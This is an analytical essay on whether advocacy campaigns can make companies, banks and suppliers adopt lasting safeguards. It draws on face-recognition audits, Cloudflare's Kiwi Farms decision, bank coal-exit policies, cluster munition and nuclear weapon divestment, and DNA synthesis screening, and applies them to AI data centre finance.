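
Amazon's announcement didn't mention its critics, so it's hard to know what persuaded the company. The ACLU, employees and shareholders had pressed it for two years without success, and it acted within about two weeks of George Floyd's death. The protests over his death determined when Amazon acted, but the earlier campaign probably determined what it gave up, since the campaign's demand was already well known when the protests began.

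Researchers had meanwhile shown that publicity could improve face-analysis products. In 2018 the audit *Gender Shades* tested how well services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could guess gender. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

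Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini then examined what happened after the companies had been named. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they ran the same test on new versions of the three services and added two that the first audit had left out, Amazon's and one from a smaller company, Kairos. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate, 2017 | Error rate, 2018 |
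|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies in the first audit improved a great deal, and in 2018 Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the audit, did worse than any of them. This suggests that naming a company made it fix its product. But Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, which might also have been improving. The companies in the first audit could also have tuned their services to the kind of photographs in the test. Amazon objected, fairly, that guessing someone's gender isn't the same task as matching a face to a mugshot.

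The audits did not lead any company to accept a binding condition. They mainly show what outsiders can do when they can test a product themselves. Anyone could pay to use Rekognition and measure its mistakes, as the ACLU had done for about $12. The reporting on what Unit 8200 was storing on Azure depended on leaks because outsiders had no way to test it.

### Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms

Cloudflare is best known for protecting websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, and it doesn't rent out computing for training AI models on any large scale. In 2022 one of its customers was Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users had for years harassed people, many of them transgender. That August, Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian streamer targeted by the forum, began a campaign to make Cloudflare drop it.

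On 31 August Cloudflare argued that it shouldn't withdraw protection against cyberattacks because of a website's content, much as a fire service shouldn't choose which houses to save. Three days later it blocked Kiwi Farms. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said threats on the site had escalated so quickly that he believed someone's life was in immediate danger. He also called the decision dangerous and said he was uncomfortable with it.

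Here, too, the evidence came from outside the company. Sorrenti and her supporters could collect it easily because the forum was public, which may be why the campaign took weeks instead of years.

The forum soon found other suppliers. *No Easy Way Out*, by Anh Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson, tracks it through the outages of the following months. Several technology companies had joined the effort against the forum, but it came back once the campaigners lost interest. Its traffic and number of posts ended up at about half their earlier level, so a provider can do some good even when the customer finds a substitute. The effect on a military archive is likely to be smaller, because an intelligence unit won't leave over a few weeks of interruptions, as a forum's casual users might.

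### Who judges the customer

Prince was also worried about customers other than the forum. After Cloudflare dropped two earlier websites, in 2017 and 2019, he reported that authoritarian governments increasingly asked it to drop human rights groups too, often quoting the company's own reasons. When a provider cuts off a customer that has broken no law, its executives are privately deciding a question that many people think courts and legislatures should decide.

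The objection also applies to Microsoft, since nobody elected Smith to weigh Israel's security against the privacy of Palestinian civilians. Globes argued that ending the storage of the calls could harm that security, because the army listens for people planning attacks.

Smith answered that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides what to sell. The ministry had also agreed to the terms. This argument is reasonable when the customer can switch providers, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do, but it would be weaker if all the large providers had the same terms and enforced them together. Campaigners would like that, because it would stop customers from escaping a condition by switching. But more effective conditions also give more reason to worry about who decides when a customer has broken them.

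Providers could reduce the worry by judging customers against a public standard. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that companies should be judged by whether they follow international human rights standards, including the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call for extra care in war zones. Both sides can cite the principles in a dispute, but no court hears appeals when a provider misapplies them.

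Microsoft gave Israel's defense ministry a chance to show that its use of Microsoft's cloud complied with the terms of service, which is more than many suspended customers get. But the public hasn't seen the evidence, so it can't tell whether Microsoft was too harsh or too lenient. In May 2026 EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation. Publishing them would make the procedure fairer, and would also help anyone who thinks Microsoft treated Israel unfairly.

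Heim and colleagues propose a scheme in which the government would write many of the rules and the provider would mostly apply them. Critics fear that this would let the government spy on cloud customers. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* replies that a provider would report who its customers are, not what they store, and that banks already do this. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since banks also send governments confidential reports on suspicious customers, who usually never find out.

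Leaving the rules to governments works less well when the customer is a government. Israel is unlikely to forbid surveillance by its own army, and the United States has shown little interest in forbidding American companies to assist an ally. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded can't vote in either country, so their main protection at Microsoft was the company's terms of service.

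## Whether conditions last and change what gets built

Microsoft can rewrite its terms of service, and a customer that dislikes them can move its data elsewhere, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do. So even after a campaign wins a safeguard, the company may drop it, or it may not change what anyone does.

Suppose the banks behind the Texas campus agree to require pollution controls on every gas turbine. They have adopted the condition once it is in the signed loan agreement. They keep it if they withhold payments until the developer installs the controls. But the condition changes what gets built only if the turbines are cleaner than they would have been without it. If Texas law already requires the controls, or if the developer borrows from someone else, the condition makes no difference.

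Coal is the best test because campaigners have pressed banks about it for years and researchers can track both the loans and the power plants. Most of these campaigns asked banks to stop lending rather than add conditions. The results are still useful because the effect of conditions also depends on whether borrowers can get the money elsewhere.

### How much of the money other lenders replace

If lenders withdraw an amount W, and others replace a share s of it, borrowers' funding falls by

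W × (1 − s)

Suppose banks withdraw $10 billion from coal companies and other lenders replace 80% of it (the figures are invented). Coal financing falls by $2 billion. Likewise, if banks attach a safeguard to $10 billion of loans and borrowers take 80% of that business to lenders without it, the safeguard covers only $2 billion.

The interest rate also matters. If the replacement $8 billion costs one percentage point more, the borrowers pay an extra $80 million a year, so they would do better to accept a condition that costs less than that.

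*Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) introduces its research with a real example, the American coal company CONSOL Energy. Nine banks, including Citibank, Bank of America and JPMorgan, didn't renew their commitments, which made up about $282 million of CONSOL's $400 million credit line. Four of the remaining lenders increased their commitments and five new ones joined, mostly small regional banks. Together they added about $142 million, so s was about one half and the credit line shrank to $260 million. CONSOL may also have wanted less credit, so the banks' exit may not have caused the whole reduction.

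Sometimes companies replace nearly all the lending they lose, so s is close to one. In Operation Choke Point, the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop certain kinds of business, such as payday lenders. Research that Green and Vallee cite found that the affected companies fully replaced their lost loans. Only a small group of banks had withdrawn, so the companies could borrow from many others.

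### Banks that restricted coal lending

To find out what happened across the coal industry, Green and Vallee collected the policies of 82 banks and followed the borrowing of 486 companies, which produced about 75% of the world's coal.

The policies varied widely. Green and Vallee listed 14 kinds of coal financing, such as a project loan for a new power plant, and scored each policy by the share it ruled out. MUFG, one of the lead banks on the Texas data centres, scored 0.14, or two of the 14. Its policy banned loans for new coal plants and for mines that remove mountaintops, but little else. Barclays scored 0.93. It banned project loans for new or expanded coal plants and mines, and set dates for ending loans to companies that got more than a set share of their revenue from coal: 50% from 2020, 30% from 2025 and 10% from 2030.

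They then calculated each coal company's exposure to these policies from the banks it used between 2009 and 2013. A company that raised half its debt through a bank with Barclays' score and half through a bank with no policy would have an exposure of 0.5 × 0.93, or about 0.47. Using old relationships helps separate cause from effect, because the companies had chosen their banks before anyone knew which ones would restrict coal.

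Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher issued about 20% less debt a year, though later slides put the figure at about 15%. The reduction was larger for small companies and for those that depended most on coal. Green and Vallee found no clear sign that banks without coal policies filled the gap, or that the companies raised more money by selling shares. The slides seem to show slightly more borrowing from non-bank lenders. The evidence is weak, but such a shift would matter for AI, where private-credit funds already lend a great deal.

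The policies also seem to have led owners to close power plants. In a sample of 4,100 coal-burning units, those whose owners were one standard deviation more exposed were 41% more likely to retire in any given year after 2015. As a hypothetical example, if 2% of units would otherwise have retired in a year, about 2.8% would retire with the higher exposure. Before 2015, exposure made no difference to closures, which suggests that the more exposed owners weren't already closing plants faster than others.

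It is puzzling that debt issuance fell clearly at mining companies but not at power companies, which own most of the plants. Green and Vallee suggest that power companies kept borrowing in order to move away from coal, which many of the policies allow. That is plausible, but then a shortage of money may not have closed the plants. Five banks also account for 88% of the weight in the debt estimate, so the estimate is too high if those banks' clients were struggling for some other reason.

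The working paper estimated a reduction of about one gigaton of greenhouse gases, but did not account for emissions from whatever replaced the lost electricity. The abstract of the published *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigatons. World coal production kept growing, so the banks probably reduced coal use at some companies without reversing the global trend.

Narrower policies have done less. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied banks' restrictions on mountaintop removal, in which miners blast away a summit to reach the coal. On average, neither bank lending nor this kind of mining changed meaningfully, and the banks mostly weren't acting on the restrictions they had adopted. Large banks and banks under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans, so campaigners may get more from a policy if they keep watching the bank after it announces the policy.

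### Banks that pledged net zero

The United Nations-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030 in high-emitting sectors. A bank that didn't report its progress could lose its membership, but it wasn't clear that missing a target had any consequence.

Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, used European Central Bank records to study 331 banking groups in the euro area, 34 of which had joined. They examined whether members cut lending to the sectors they had targeted, such as oil and gas, relative to their other lending. They compared any change with non-members' lending, including loans to the same companies.

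Members' lending to targeted sectors rose by about 1% on this comparison, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The margin of error rules out a cut larger than 2.7%. Members also became slightly more likely to start lending to new clients in those sectors.

There was no clear sign that the banks were instead persuading their borrowers to pollute less. Companies whose main bank had joined were no more likely to set climate targets, and their measured emissions didn't detectably fall, though the emissions test covered only 844 companies and could have missed a reduction of about 7%.

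Joining did help the banks' reputations. Their environmental, social and governance ratings rose by more than half a grade on average after the alliance began, so a bank could benefit from joining even if it had no plans to change its lending.

The study covers lending only up to 2023, but the first targets were for 2030, so some banks may have intended to act later. With the alliance gone, outsiders will find it harder to learn whether they would have.

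### Why a coal ban worked better than a net-zero target

Market share doesn't explain the difference. The banks that adopted coal policies had supplied about 60% of the coal industry's debt, and alliance members made more than 60% of bank loans in Europe.

A policy's precision probably explains more. A loan officer can see that Barclays' policy rules out a loan for a new coal plant, but a bank with only a 2030 emissions target can approve that loan today and plan to make up for it later. To test this, Green and Vallee controlled for whether a coal company's banks had also made broad climate commitments. The estimated effect of the coal policies hardly changed, which suggests that the specific bans mattered.

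The industries also differ. Coal companies depend heavily on banks that know them, and a company that loses one may struggle to find another lender. Sastry and colleagues studied sectors with many stronger borrowers. Their mining category also combines coal with oil, gas and metals, which could hide a fall in coal lending alone.

Campaigners concerned about AI should therefore ask for rules that a bank can apply to a single loan. One such rule, similar to the coal bans, is "no payment until every turbine has a valid air permit." A promise to "finance AI responsibly" is more like a net-zero target, and a bank could probably keep lending as before without obviously breaking it.

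Banks may well drop even a precise policy if their government changes course. Jamet and Bousquet examined 111 banks in 31 countries and found that banks' plans for leaving coal reflected their home countries' energy and environmental policies. Apart from size, the banks' own characteristics, such as profitability and exposure to coal, had no effect.

### The reversals of 2025

The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to an AFP report carried by Terra Daily. After Donald Trump won the US election in November 2024, six large American banks left, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America. Canadian and Japanese banks followed. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reported that some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke competition law. There was a similar worry about the Equator Principles when American banks were leaving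 them.

On 27 August 2025 the alliance's steering group asked members to vote on ending the membership model, according to its UN host, UNEP FI (2025). Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reported that the members agreed and the alliance closed on 3 October, leaving its guidance online for any bank to use. The alliance hadn't detectably changed lending, so its end may have had little direct effect on borrowers. Bank financing of fossil fuels was already rising again, according to BankTrack's *Annual Report 2025* (Brightwell, 2026).

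The US government has also made it riskier for banks to restrict clients that the public dislikes. On 7 August 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, against what it calls "politicized or unlawful debanking". This includes refusing customers or giving them worse terms because the bank disfavours their lawful business for political reasons. Trump also told regulators to remove "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will cost a bank money, from their guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already stopped examining banks for it in March, and the Federal Reserve announced the same change in June.

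A bank facing a campaign therefore no longer has to worry that its federal supervisor will mark it down for bad publicity, but it may worry that a regulator will punish it for giving in. Depositors can still leave, and the Federal Reserve said banks could continue to consider reputation in their own decisions.

The order affects some safeguards more than others. A bank can still require air permits, because a developer without them might be unable to repay the loan. Refusing to finance a data centre because its tenant has a lawful surveillance contract would be harder to justify.

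Citigroup had already dropped a similar condition. After the 2018 Florida school shooting, it began requiring its retail clients to sell guns only to people who had passed a background check and to restrict sales to buyers under 21. It ended the policy in June 2025, when banks were under pressure over their treatment of lawful businesses.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles listing uses of AI that it wouldn't pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025, and the employees who had won the pledge had no contract they could use to enforce it. Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support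 national security.

The table compares these safeguards with two from earlier disputes that were part of a contract.

| Safeguard | Form | Who could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' net-zero targets under the alliance | Pledge | Each bank | Many members left, and the alliance closed in October 2025 |
| Google's ban on weapons work | Pledge | Google | Google removed it in February 2025 |
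| Citigroup's gun policy | Internal policy | Citigroup | Citigroup ended it in June 2025 |
| Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance | Terms of service | Microsoft | Microsoft enforced it in September 2025 |
| Environmental terms for the Pangue dam | Loan contract | The IFC, or the borrower by repaying | The borrower repaid early |

Contract terms are harder to escape than pledges, but they protect people only while the contract lasts. Microsoft can offer its next customer different terms. The loan for the Texas campus lasts six years at most, while the buildings could operate for decades. When the developer refinances, campaigners will have to persuade the new lenders to include the same covenants.

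A safeguard built into the facility can outlast the loan. If a covenant requires the developer to fit pollution controls to its turbines, the equipment will still be there after the developer repays the banks, although someone has to maintain it. By contrast, a promise to monitor noise every month could end at repayment.

### Whether AI borrowers can go elsewhere

If a bank is reluctant to lend, large AI companies such as Amazon can use their own profits or issue bonds instead, which most coal companies would find much harder. TotalEnergies, the French oil company, was in a similar position when campaigners persuaded many banks not to finance its East African oil pipeline. The company had to pay for most of the pipeline itself, which BankTrack counts as a success. This tied up the company's money, but construction continued.

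Smaller AI borrowers can turn to private credit or bonds, and a guarantee from Nvidia may reassure lenders. Nvidia wants to sell chips, so it has little reason to insist on conditions that would slow construction.

Banks could partly close the bond route, because they arrange bond sales. The coal policies that Green and Vallee studied typically covered arranging bonds as well as making loans. A similar policy on data centres could reach bond-financed projects such as the Michigan campus.

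Borrowers had fewer alternatives in 2026 as credit tightened. *Loan investors push back as debt market concerns rise*, an August Bloomberg report published in The Star, described CoreWeave paying 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate on a $2.6 billion loan, up from the 4.25 to 4.5 points first discussed. The increase added about $30 million a year in interest. Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, changed about two dozen provisions to complete a $5 billion refinancing and gave up the right to move collateral out of investors' reach.

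These deals show that lenders can get new terms when money is scarce. If a lender had offered CoreWeave the lower rate in exchange for a safety condition, CoreWeave could have spent up to about $30 million a year meeting it and been no worse off. But the lender would have had to give up that $30 million a year in interest. The protections investors reportedly won were financial, and there is no sign that they asked for cleaner turbines or safer AI models.

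Tighter credit could also make lenders stricter about safety covenants, as Bird and colleagues found it did with financial covenants. When credit is tight, a borrower that angers its lender by breaking a covenant can't count on finding another, though the lender may prefer to sell the loan.

Nobody appears to have measured s for AI lending. It is probably close to one for the richest cloud companies. For CoreWeave or a developer like Vantage, it was probably well below one in late 2026, though it would rise again if debt markets recovered.

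If a borrower can't replace its lender, the project may still go ahead with another company. When lenders balked at Oracle as the tenant for the expansion in Abilene, Crusoe leased it to Microsoft. Conditions that only weaker companies have to accept could likewise move construction to stronger ones, and neighbours would still live beside the same turbines.

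## Whether advocacy works where no local community is harmed

People who live near a data centre can object to its permits, sue over its noise and hear whether new fans are quieter. Many other dangers don't threaten one particular community. A nuclear war could kill people almost anywhere, a virus built from mail-order DNA could start spreading in any city, and nobody can say in advance whom an AI model might harm. Campaigners have also asked investors and suppliers to act on dangers like these, but there is a serious argument that such campaigns are likely to fail.

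### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could reason as follows:

1. A successful campaign needs a harm that people can trace to the activity a bank is financing. Otherwise the bank can deny that its money hurt anyone.
2. It needs somebody entitled to speak for the people harmed. Courts and complaint offices rarely listen to anyone else, and the World Bank's Inspection Panel normally hears only affected people or their local representatives.
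3. It needs a decision that opponents can delay, such as a building permit, because delay costs the company and its lenders money.
4. It needs a demand that outsiders can check. Otherwise the company can agree to it and carry on as before.
5. A local community supplies all four of these things.
6. A harm that falls on everyone, or that hasn't happened yet, supplies none of them.
7. Campaigns against such harms should therefore fail.

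Many past campaigns involved a local community facing harm. The people whose villages the Narmada reservoir would flood could point to the dam, testify about it, delay the World Bank's money and see whether anyone had resettled them. Campaigns like theirs show that these advantages help, but not that a campaign is hopeless without them or that only a local community can provide them.

Campaigners can show that a product is dangerous by pointing to people it has already injured elsewhere. If it hasn't injured anyone, they can run a test, for example by trying to buy something that no supplier should sell to a stranger. A test shows that the harm is possible, though not how likely it is.

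A law can let an organisation speak for people who can't be identified yet. Dutch law, for example, lets some associations and foundations sue on behalf of the public. The Urgenda Foundation used this right to win a court order requiring the Dutch government to cut greenhouse-gas emissions faster, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. Pension savers can also complain about their fund's investments without having suffered any harm, though the fund usually doesn't have to act on the complaint.

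Advocates can often check whether a demand has been met without relying on a local community. Neighbours are the best judges of a data centre's noise, but anyone with access to a shareholdings database can check whether a pension fund owns shares in a bomb maker.

Delay is the hardest to replace. Selling a company's shares doesn't stop its factory, even briefly. The nearest substitute is a funder or customer who can withhold money the company needs until it meets a condition.

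Banks restricted coal lending largely because of climate change, which affects everyone, so the sceptic's conclusion has at least one exception. But coal mines and power plants also pollute the air and water around them, so coal is a poor test, and weapons and synthetic DNA are better ones.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Many don't explode when they land and can kill people who find them years later. In 2003 campaign groups founded the Cluster Munition Coalition to end the use of these weapons. In May 2008 governments meeting in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them, or to help anyone else do so.

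Most victims of cluster munitions lived far from the banks that financed the manufacturers, but some spoke for the campaign. Phongsavath Manithong, from Laos, lost an arm and his eyesight at 16 while walking home from school, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). The Cluster Munition Coalition (2016) featured him when it launched a report on 158 financial institutions that had invested more than $28 billion in seven manufacturers. The bombing of Laos had ended decades earlier, so those investments hadn't paid for the bomb that injured him. He could still show investors what cluster munitions do, and the campaign never had to trace a particular injury to a particular loan.

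The 2016 report was one of nine that the Dutch peace group PAX published between 2009 and 2018, at first with the Belgian group FairFin. *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* (Beenes and Uiterwaal, 2018) explains the method used in the last one. Researchers searched company publications, trade journals and government budgets for companies that had made cluster munitions, or key components of them, since the convention's adoption. A company counted even if the weapons brought in only 1% of its revenue, because it could move money between product lines. The researchers then searched financial databases and annual reports for each company's investors and lenders, and named the larger ones in a "Hall of Shame". A "Hall of Fame" listed institutions that had fully excluded the manufacturers. Campaigners could therefore demand that institutions stop financing the listed companies, which was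 easy to check.

The last edition named 88 institutions with $8.7 billion invested, down from 166 with $31 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall came from two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, which had said they no longer made the weapons, so their investors could drop off the list without selling any shares.

Only seven of the 88 institutions were based in countries that had joined the convention. Beenes and Uiterwaal take this as a sign of the convention's effect, but it is a weak one, because the remaining manufacturers were all in Brazil, China, India and South Korea, none of which had joined, and investors tend to favour companies in their own country.

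Some parliaments turned the campaigners' demand into law. Belgium banned financing cluster munition manufacturers before the Convention on Cluster Munitions existed. According to Stop Explosive Investments' *States Banning Investments* (2014), the Belgian ban covers loans, bank guarantees and securities a bank buys for itself, while Ireland's covers only public money. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) counts 11 countries with laws against such investment. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *States Parties with specific implementation law for CCM* counts 12, including Afghanistan. At least 38 governments hold that the convention's ban on assistance forbids investing in manufacturers, though Germany, Japan and Sweden disagree.

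On paper, these laws are stronger than anything depositors have won. Legislators passed them without anyone injured by a cluster munition having to sue a bank, so the campaign did not need the claimant that the sceptic thinks is necessary.

The effect on manufacturers is harder to establish. The Cluster Munition Coalition says five companies stopped production "in part due to inquiries from financial institutions": Elbit Systems of Israel, Singapore Technologies Engineering, Lockheed Martin, Orbital ATK and Textron. The coalition ran the campaign, so it has an interest in crediting it. When Textron stopped in 2016, it cited regulatory scrutiny and falling orders, according to Common Dreams (2016). Common Dreams' *Middle East and North Africa US Cuts Cluster Bomb Supply* (2009) reported that the United States had also restricted exports, first for one year from December 2007 and then permanently.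 A company selling fewer of these weapons had less reason to put up with investors' questions. Those questions probably led some companies to stop sooner, but the evidence doesn't show how much sooner.

A government can also find another manufacturer. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known producer of cluster munitions had stopped making them, but Mines Action Canada reports that Israel has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Defense Department. The Pentagon could therefore still order the weapons abroad after several American suppliers had left the business. In February 2026, Pax Christi USA (2026) and other groups urged Congress to block a $210 million purchase of cluster munitions.

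The ban has held up much better among the convention's members. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) found no confirmed use by any of them since 2008, and 42 members have destroyed their stockpiles, which totaled nearly 1.5 million munitions. But countries outside the convention, including Russia, Ukraine and Iran, still use the weapons, which killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave the convention.

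### Nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests have campaigned against the weapons for decades, but the people now at risk are those who would be near a future explosion.

PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) used much the same approach as the cluster-munitions campaign. Their report series, *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, names companies that build or maintain nuclear weapons and the institutions that finance them. The legal argument carried over too. According to Stop Explosive Investments' *Arguments for a ban on investments in CM producers* (2017), many governments negotiating a treaty against nuclear weapons in 2017 said that investing in their production would count as assisting it. The treaty took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

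The number of investors in nuclear-weapon manufacturers fell for several years. *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*, by ICAN's Muñoz, puts the drop at a quarter between 2021 and the 2024 analysis. A separate study in the series, summarised in Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction*, assessed how far 109 institutions' public policies excluded these manufacturers.

The trend then reversed. PAX and ICAN's *Investing in the Arms Race*, published in April 2026, counted 301 institutions with significant ties to the manufacturers between January 2023 and September 2025, up from 260. (PAX's *Don't Bank on the Bomb 2026* gives the earlier figure as 206, probably a transposition.) The institutions held $709 billion in the companies' shares and bonds, over $195 billion more than in the previous analysis. Much of that increase could come from higher share prices rather than new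 purchases. Loans and underwriting also rose by $29.8 billion, which is better evidence that institutions changed their minds, because a bank has to decide to make a loan.

Many institutions kept their exclusions, but PAX and ICAN say some announced policy changes after arms companies and government officials pushed for more private investment in defence. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments wanted to rearm, and a fund that excluded arms makers risked looking unpatriotic and missing rising share prices. In the acceptance rule, these risks raise C, the cost of doing what campaigners ask. Managers could also drop an exclusion list on their own authority.

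Even when investors divested, they had little influence over the manufacturers, whose customers are governments. PAX and ICAN estimate the potential value of Honeywell's outstanding nuclear-weapons contracts at $75 billion or more. A company with that much government work has less to lose when an investor sells its shares than a developer does when a bank withholds a construction loan.

American opponents of nuclear weapons got further by using an environmental law. In September 2024, a judge ruled that the agency that makes US warheads had not properly studied the environmental effects of its plan to produce plutonium cores at two sites. The agency then had to do the study and hold public hearings, which took place in May 2026 near the two sites and in other cities, according to the Arms Control Association. The ruling concerned the effects of making the weapons, not the risk of nuclear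 war. That supports the sceptic, because the opponents found a decision they could challenge only when they turned to local harm.

### DNA synthesis

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories. Most of it goes into ordinary research, but someone could try to use it to rebuild a dangerous virus. Like compute providers, these companies sell a general tool and usually can't see what customers do with it.

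In June 2006 the Guardian reported that its science correspondent had ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA and received it at his home. *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* (Morton, 2006) reported that the seller, a British company called VH Bio, hadn't compared the order with the DNA of dangerous organisms. *DNA sequences of smallpox and other pathogens available online* (Down To Earth, 2006) reported that the order was 78 letters long and that the company's chairman said it didn't usually screen orders of fewer than 100.

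The purchase was less alarming than it sounds. The smallpox genome has about 185,000 letters, according to The Register's *UK paper buys smallpox online* (2006), so a terrorist would need nearly 2,400 pieces of that length, and would then have to join them and turn the result into a working virus. In *Comments on Mail Ordering Smallpox Genes*, Carlson (2006) complained that the story was badly reported and added little to the debate about biological threats. But the purchase did show that a stranger could order part of the smallpox genome without anyone asking why.

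Some companies were already screening orders before the story appeared. In 2005 New Scientist asked 16 companies about their screening. Of the 12 that replied, five checked every order, four checked some and three none, according to UPI (2005). Bioethics Today's *The Bioweapon is In the Mail* describes how BaseClear, a Dutch company, received an order from a Hotmail address for a modified sequence from a hepatitis-like virus. BaseClear turned it down when the customer didn't answer its questions.

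In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a screening protocol. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and investigate or refuse anything suspicious. The Guardian may have hurried the companies along, but it was not the only influence. GMWatch's *Synthetic biology call for views Royal Society* mentions talk of an industry group in late 2006, and by then scientists had been concerned for several years.

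The companies also had their own good reasons to agree. Software could do much of the checking, few honest customers would object, and an attack using material one of them had shipped would have been a disaster for the whole industry. Agreeing was easy for them, so the press didn't have to threaten them with much.

The protocol is voluntary, so a customer can avoid it by ordering from a company that hasn't joined. In 2024 the White House science office announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened their orders, a condition that would reach more suppliers. This works much like a condition precedent in a loan. The government can withhold its money without anyone having to sue or hold up a permit, so suppliers that want to sell to those researchers have to screen.

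The condition had little time to work. In May 2025 President Trump told the office to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. The administration's AI plan that July called for a similar funding condition with stronger enforcement. Both administrations therefore supported the idea, but researchers still had no settled rule to follow in 2025.

Outsiders can test suppliers much as the Guardian did. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A protocol can evidently spread through an industry and still fail to stop a customer who tries to get around it.

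### What replaced the local community

| | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deaths and injuries, mostly far from the lenders | Mainly a possible future war | A possible future epidemic |
| Who spoke for those at risk | Survivors and campaign groups | Survivors of past explosions, campaign groups | Journalists and scientists |
| Point of pressure | Investors, then parliaments | Investors | Suppliers, then a public funder |
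| Form of condition | Treaty, national laws, exclusion lists | Mostly exclusion lists | Voluntary code, then a funding condition |
| Result | Several producers left, but some production has resumed | Investors fell in number, then rose | Many suppliers screen, but tests still get through |

In each case, campaigners, journalists or scientists found a demand that they could verify had been met, and somebody credible to make it. They had much more trouble imposing serious consequences for refusal. Investors could sell their shares in a weapons manufacturer, but governments kept buying its weapons. The US government had more power over DNA suppliers because the suppliers' customers depend on federal grants.

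The cases also suggest that distance from the victims matters less than the form of the condition. Exclusion lists for nuclear weapons began to weaken when governments wanted to rearm, while national laws against financing cluster munitions are still in place. But cluster munitions are easier to give up than nuclear weapons, which several governments consider essential to their survival, so the laws may not explain the difference. Three well-known campaigns also provide little evidence of how many others failed unnoticed.

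### Bodily harm and short causal chains

Keck and Sikkink, the political scientists who described the "boomerang", argued that international campaigns do best when the harm is physical, the victims are vulnerable, and a short causal chain links the victims to whoever is responsible. One of their examples was the women's movement. According to Brown's summary of their book, international women's networks grew quickly once they took up violence against women. Earlier campaigns on suffrage, discrimination and equality had never attracted as much attention. Keck and Sikkink suggested that people in many cultures may respond instinctively to "practices that result in bodily harm to vulnerable individuals".

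Cluster munitions fit this best. A company makes a bomb, an army drops it, and a child picks up a piece that didn't explode. The investor is one step further removed from the harm, but the connection is still easy to explain.

Nuclear weapons would cause enormous bodily harm, but the link between a bank's loan and a destroyed city is indirect, because it runs through a manufacturer, a government and a decision to launch. People also disagree about whether the weapons make that outcome more likely. Supporters of deterrence say that they prevent wars, an argument nobody makes about the unexploded cluster bomblets in Laos.

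DNA synthesis is the case that least fits the idea that advocacy needs a story people can follow. Nobody had been hurt, and turning a parcel of DNA into an epidemic takes many difficult steps, yet the industry adopted a common protocol fairly quickly. A large public campaign does need such a story, but that kind of campaign may not be necessary when the demand falls on a few companies and costs them little to meet.

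The findings on French bank deposits are harder to reconcile with the claim. Customers reacted to criticism over climate change, where the causal chain is very long, but showed no detectable reaction to criticism over human rights and other social issues. There may have been too few social cases to show an effect. Or decades of climate campaigning may have taught people how the causal chain works, in which case its length matters less once a cause is familiar.

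### Legal opinions in place of a claimant

Climate campaigners are now trying to make a case against development banks without an identifiable victim, by arguing that the banks have a legal duty to avoid climate harm. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a country which fails to protect the climate, for example by subsidising fossil fuels, may be breaking international law. Bank Climate Advocates, a San Francisco group, then asked two legal scholars, Johanna Lorenzo and Jolene Lin, whether the same applied to development banks. In a legal opinion that November, they concluded that the banks, and the governments that own them, have the same duties as states to avoid environmental harm, according to GlobalCapital's *Awareness of fossil fuel legal risk spreads across MDBs* (2026).

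Bank Climate Advocates and its partners have written to all eight major development banks, including the World Bank. They want the banks to measure each project's emissions using the best available science, compare the project with cleaner alternatives and publish the results. Jason Weiner, who runs the group, says this would rule out fossil fuels in all but exceptional cases.

If the scholars are right, a bank breaches its duty when it approves a gas plant without taking proper care, even if no victim comes forward, so nobody would have to prove that the plant caused a particular flood. Outsiders could also check compliance by seeing whether the bank published a comparison with cleaner alternatives.

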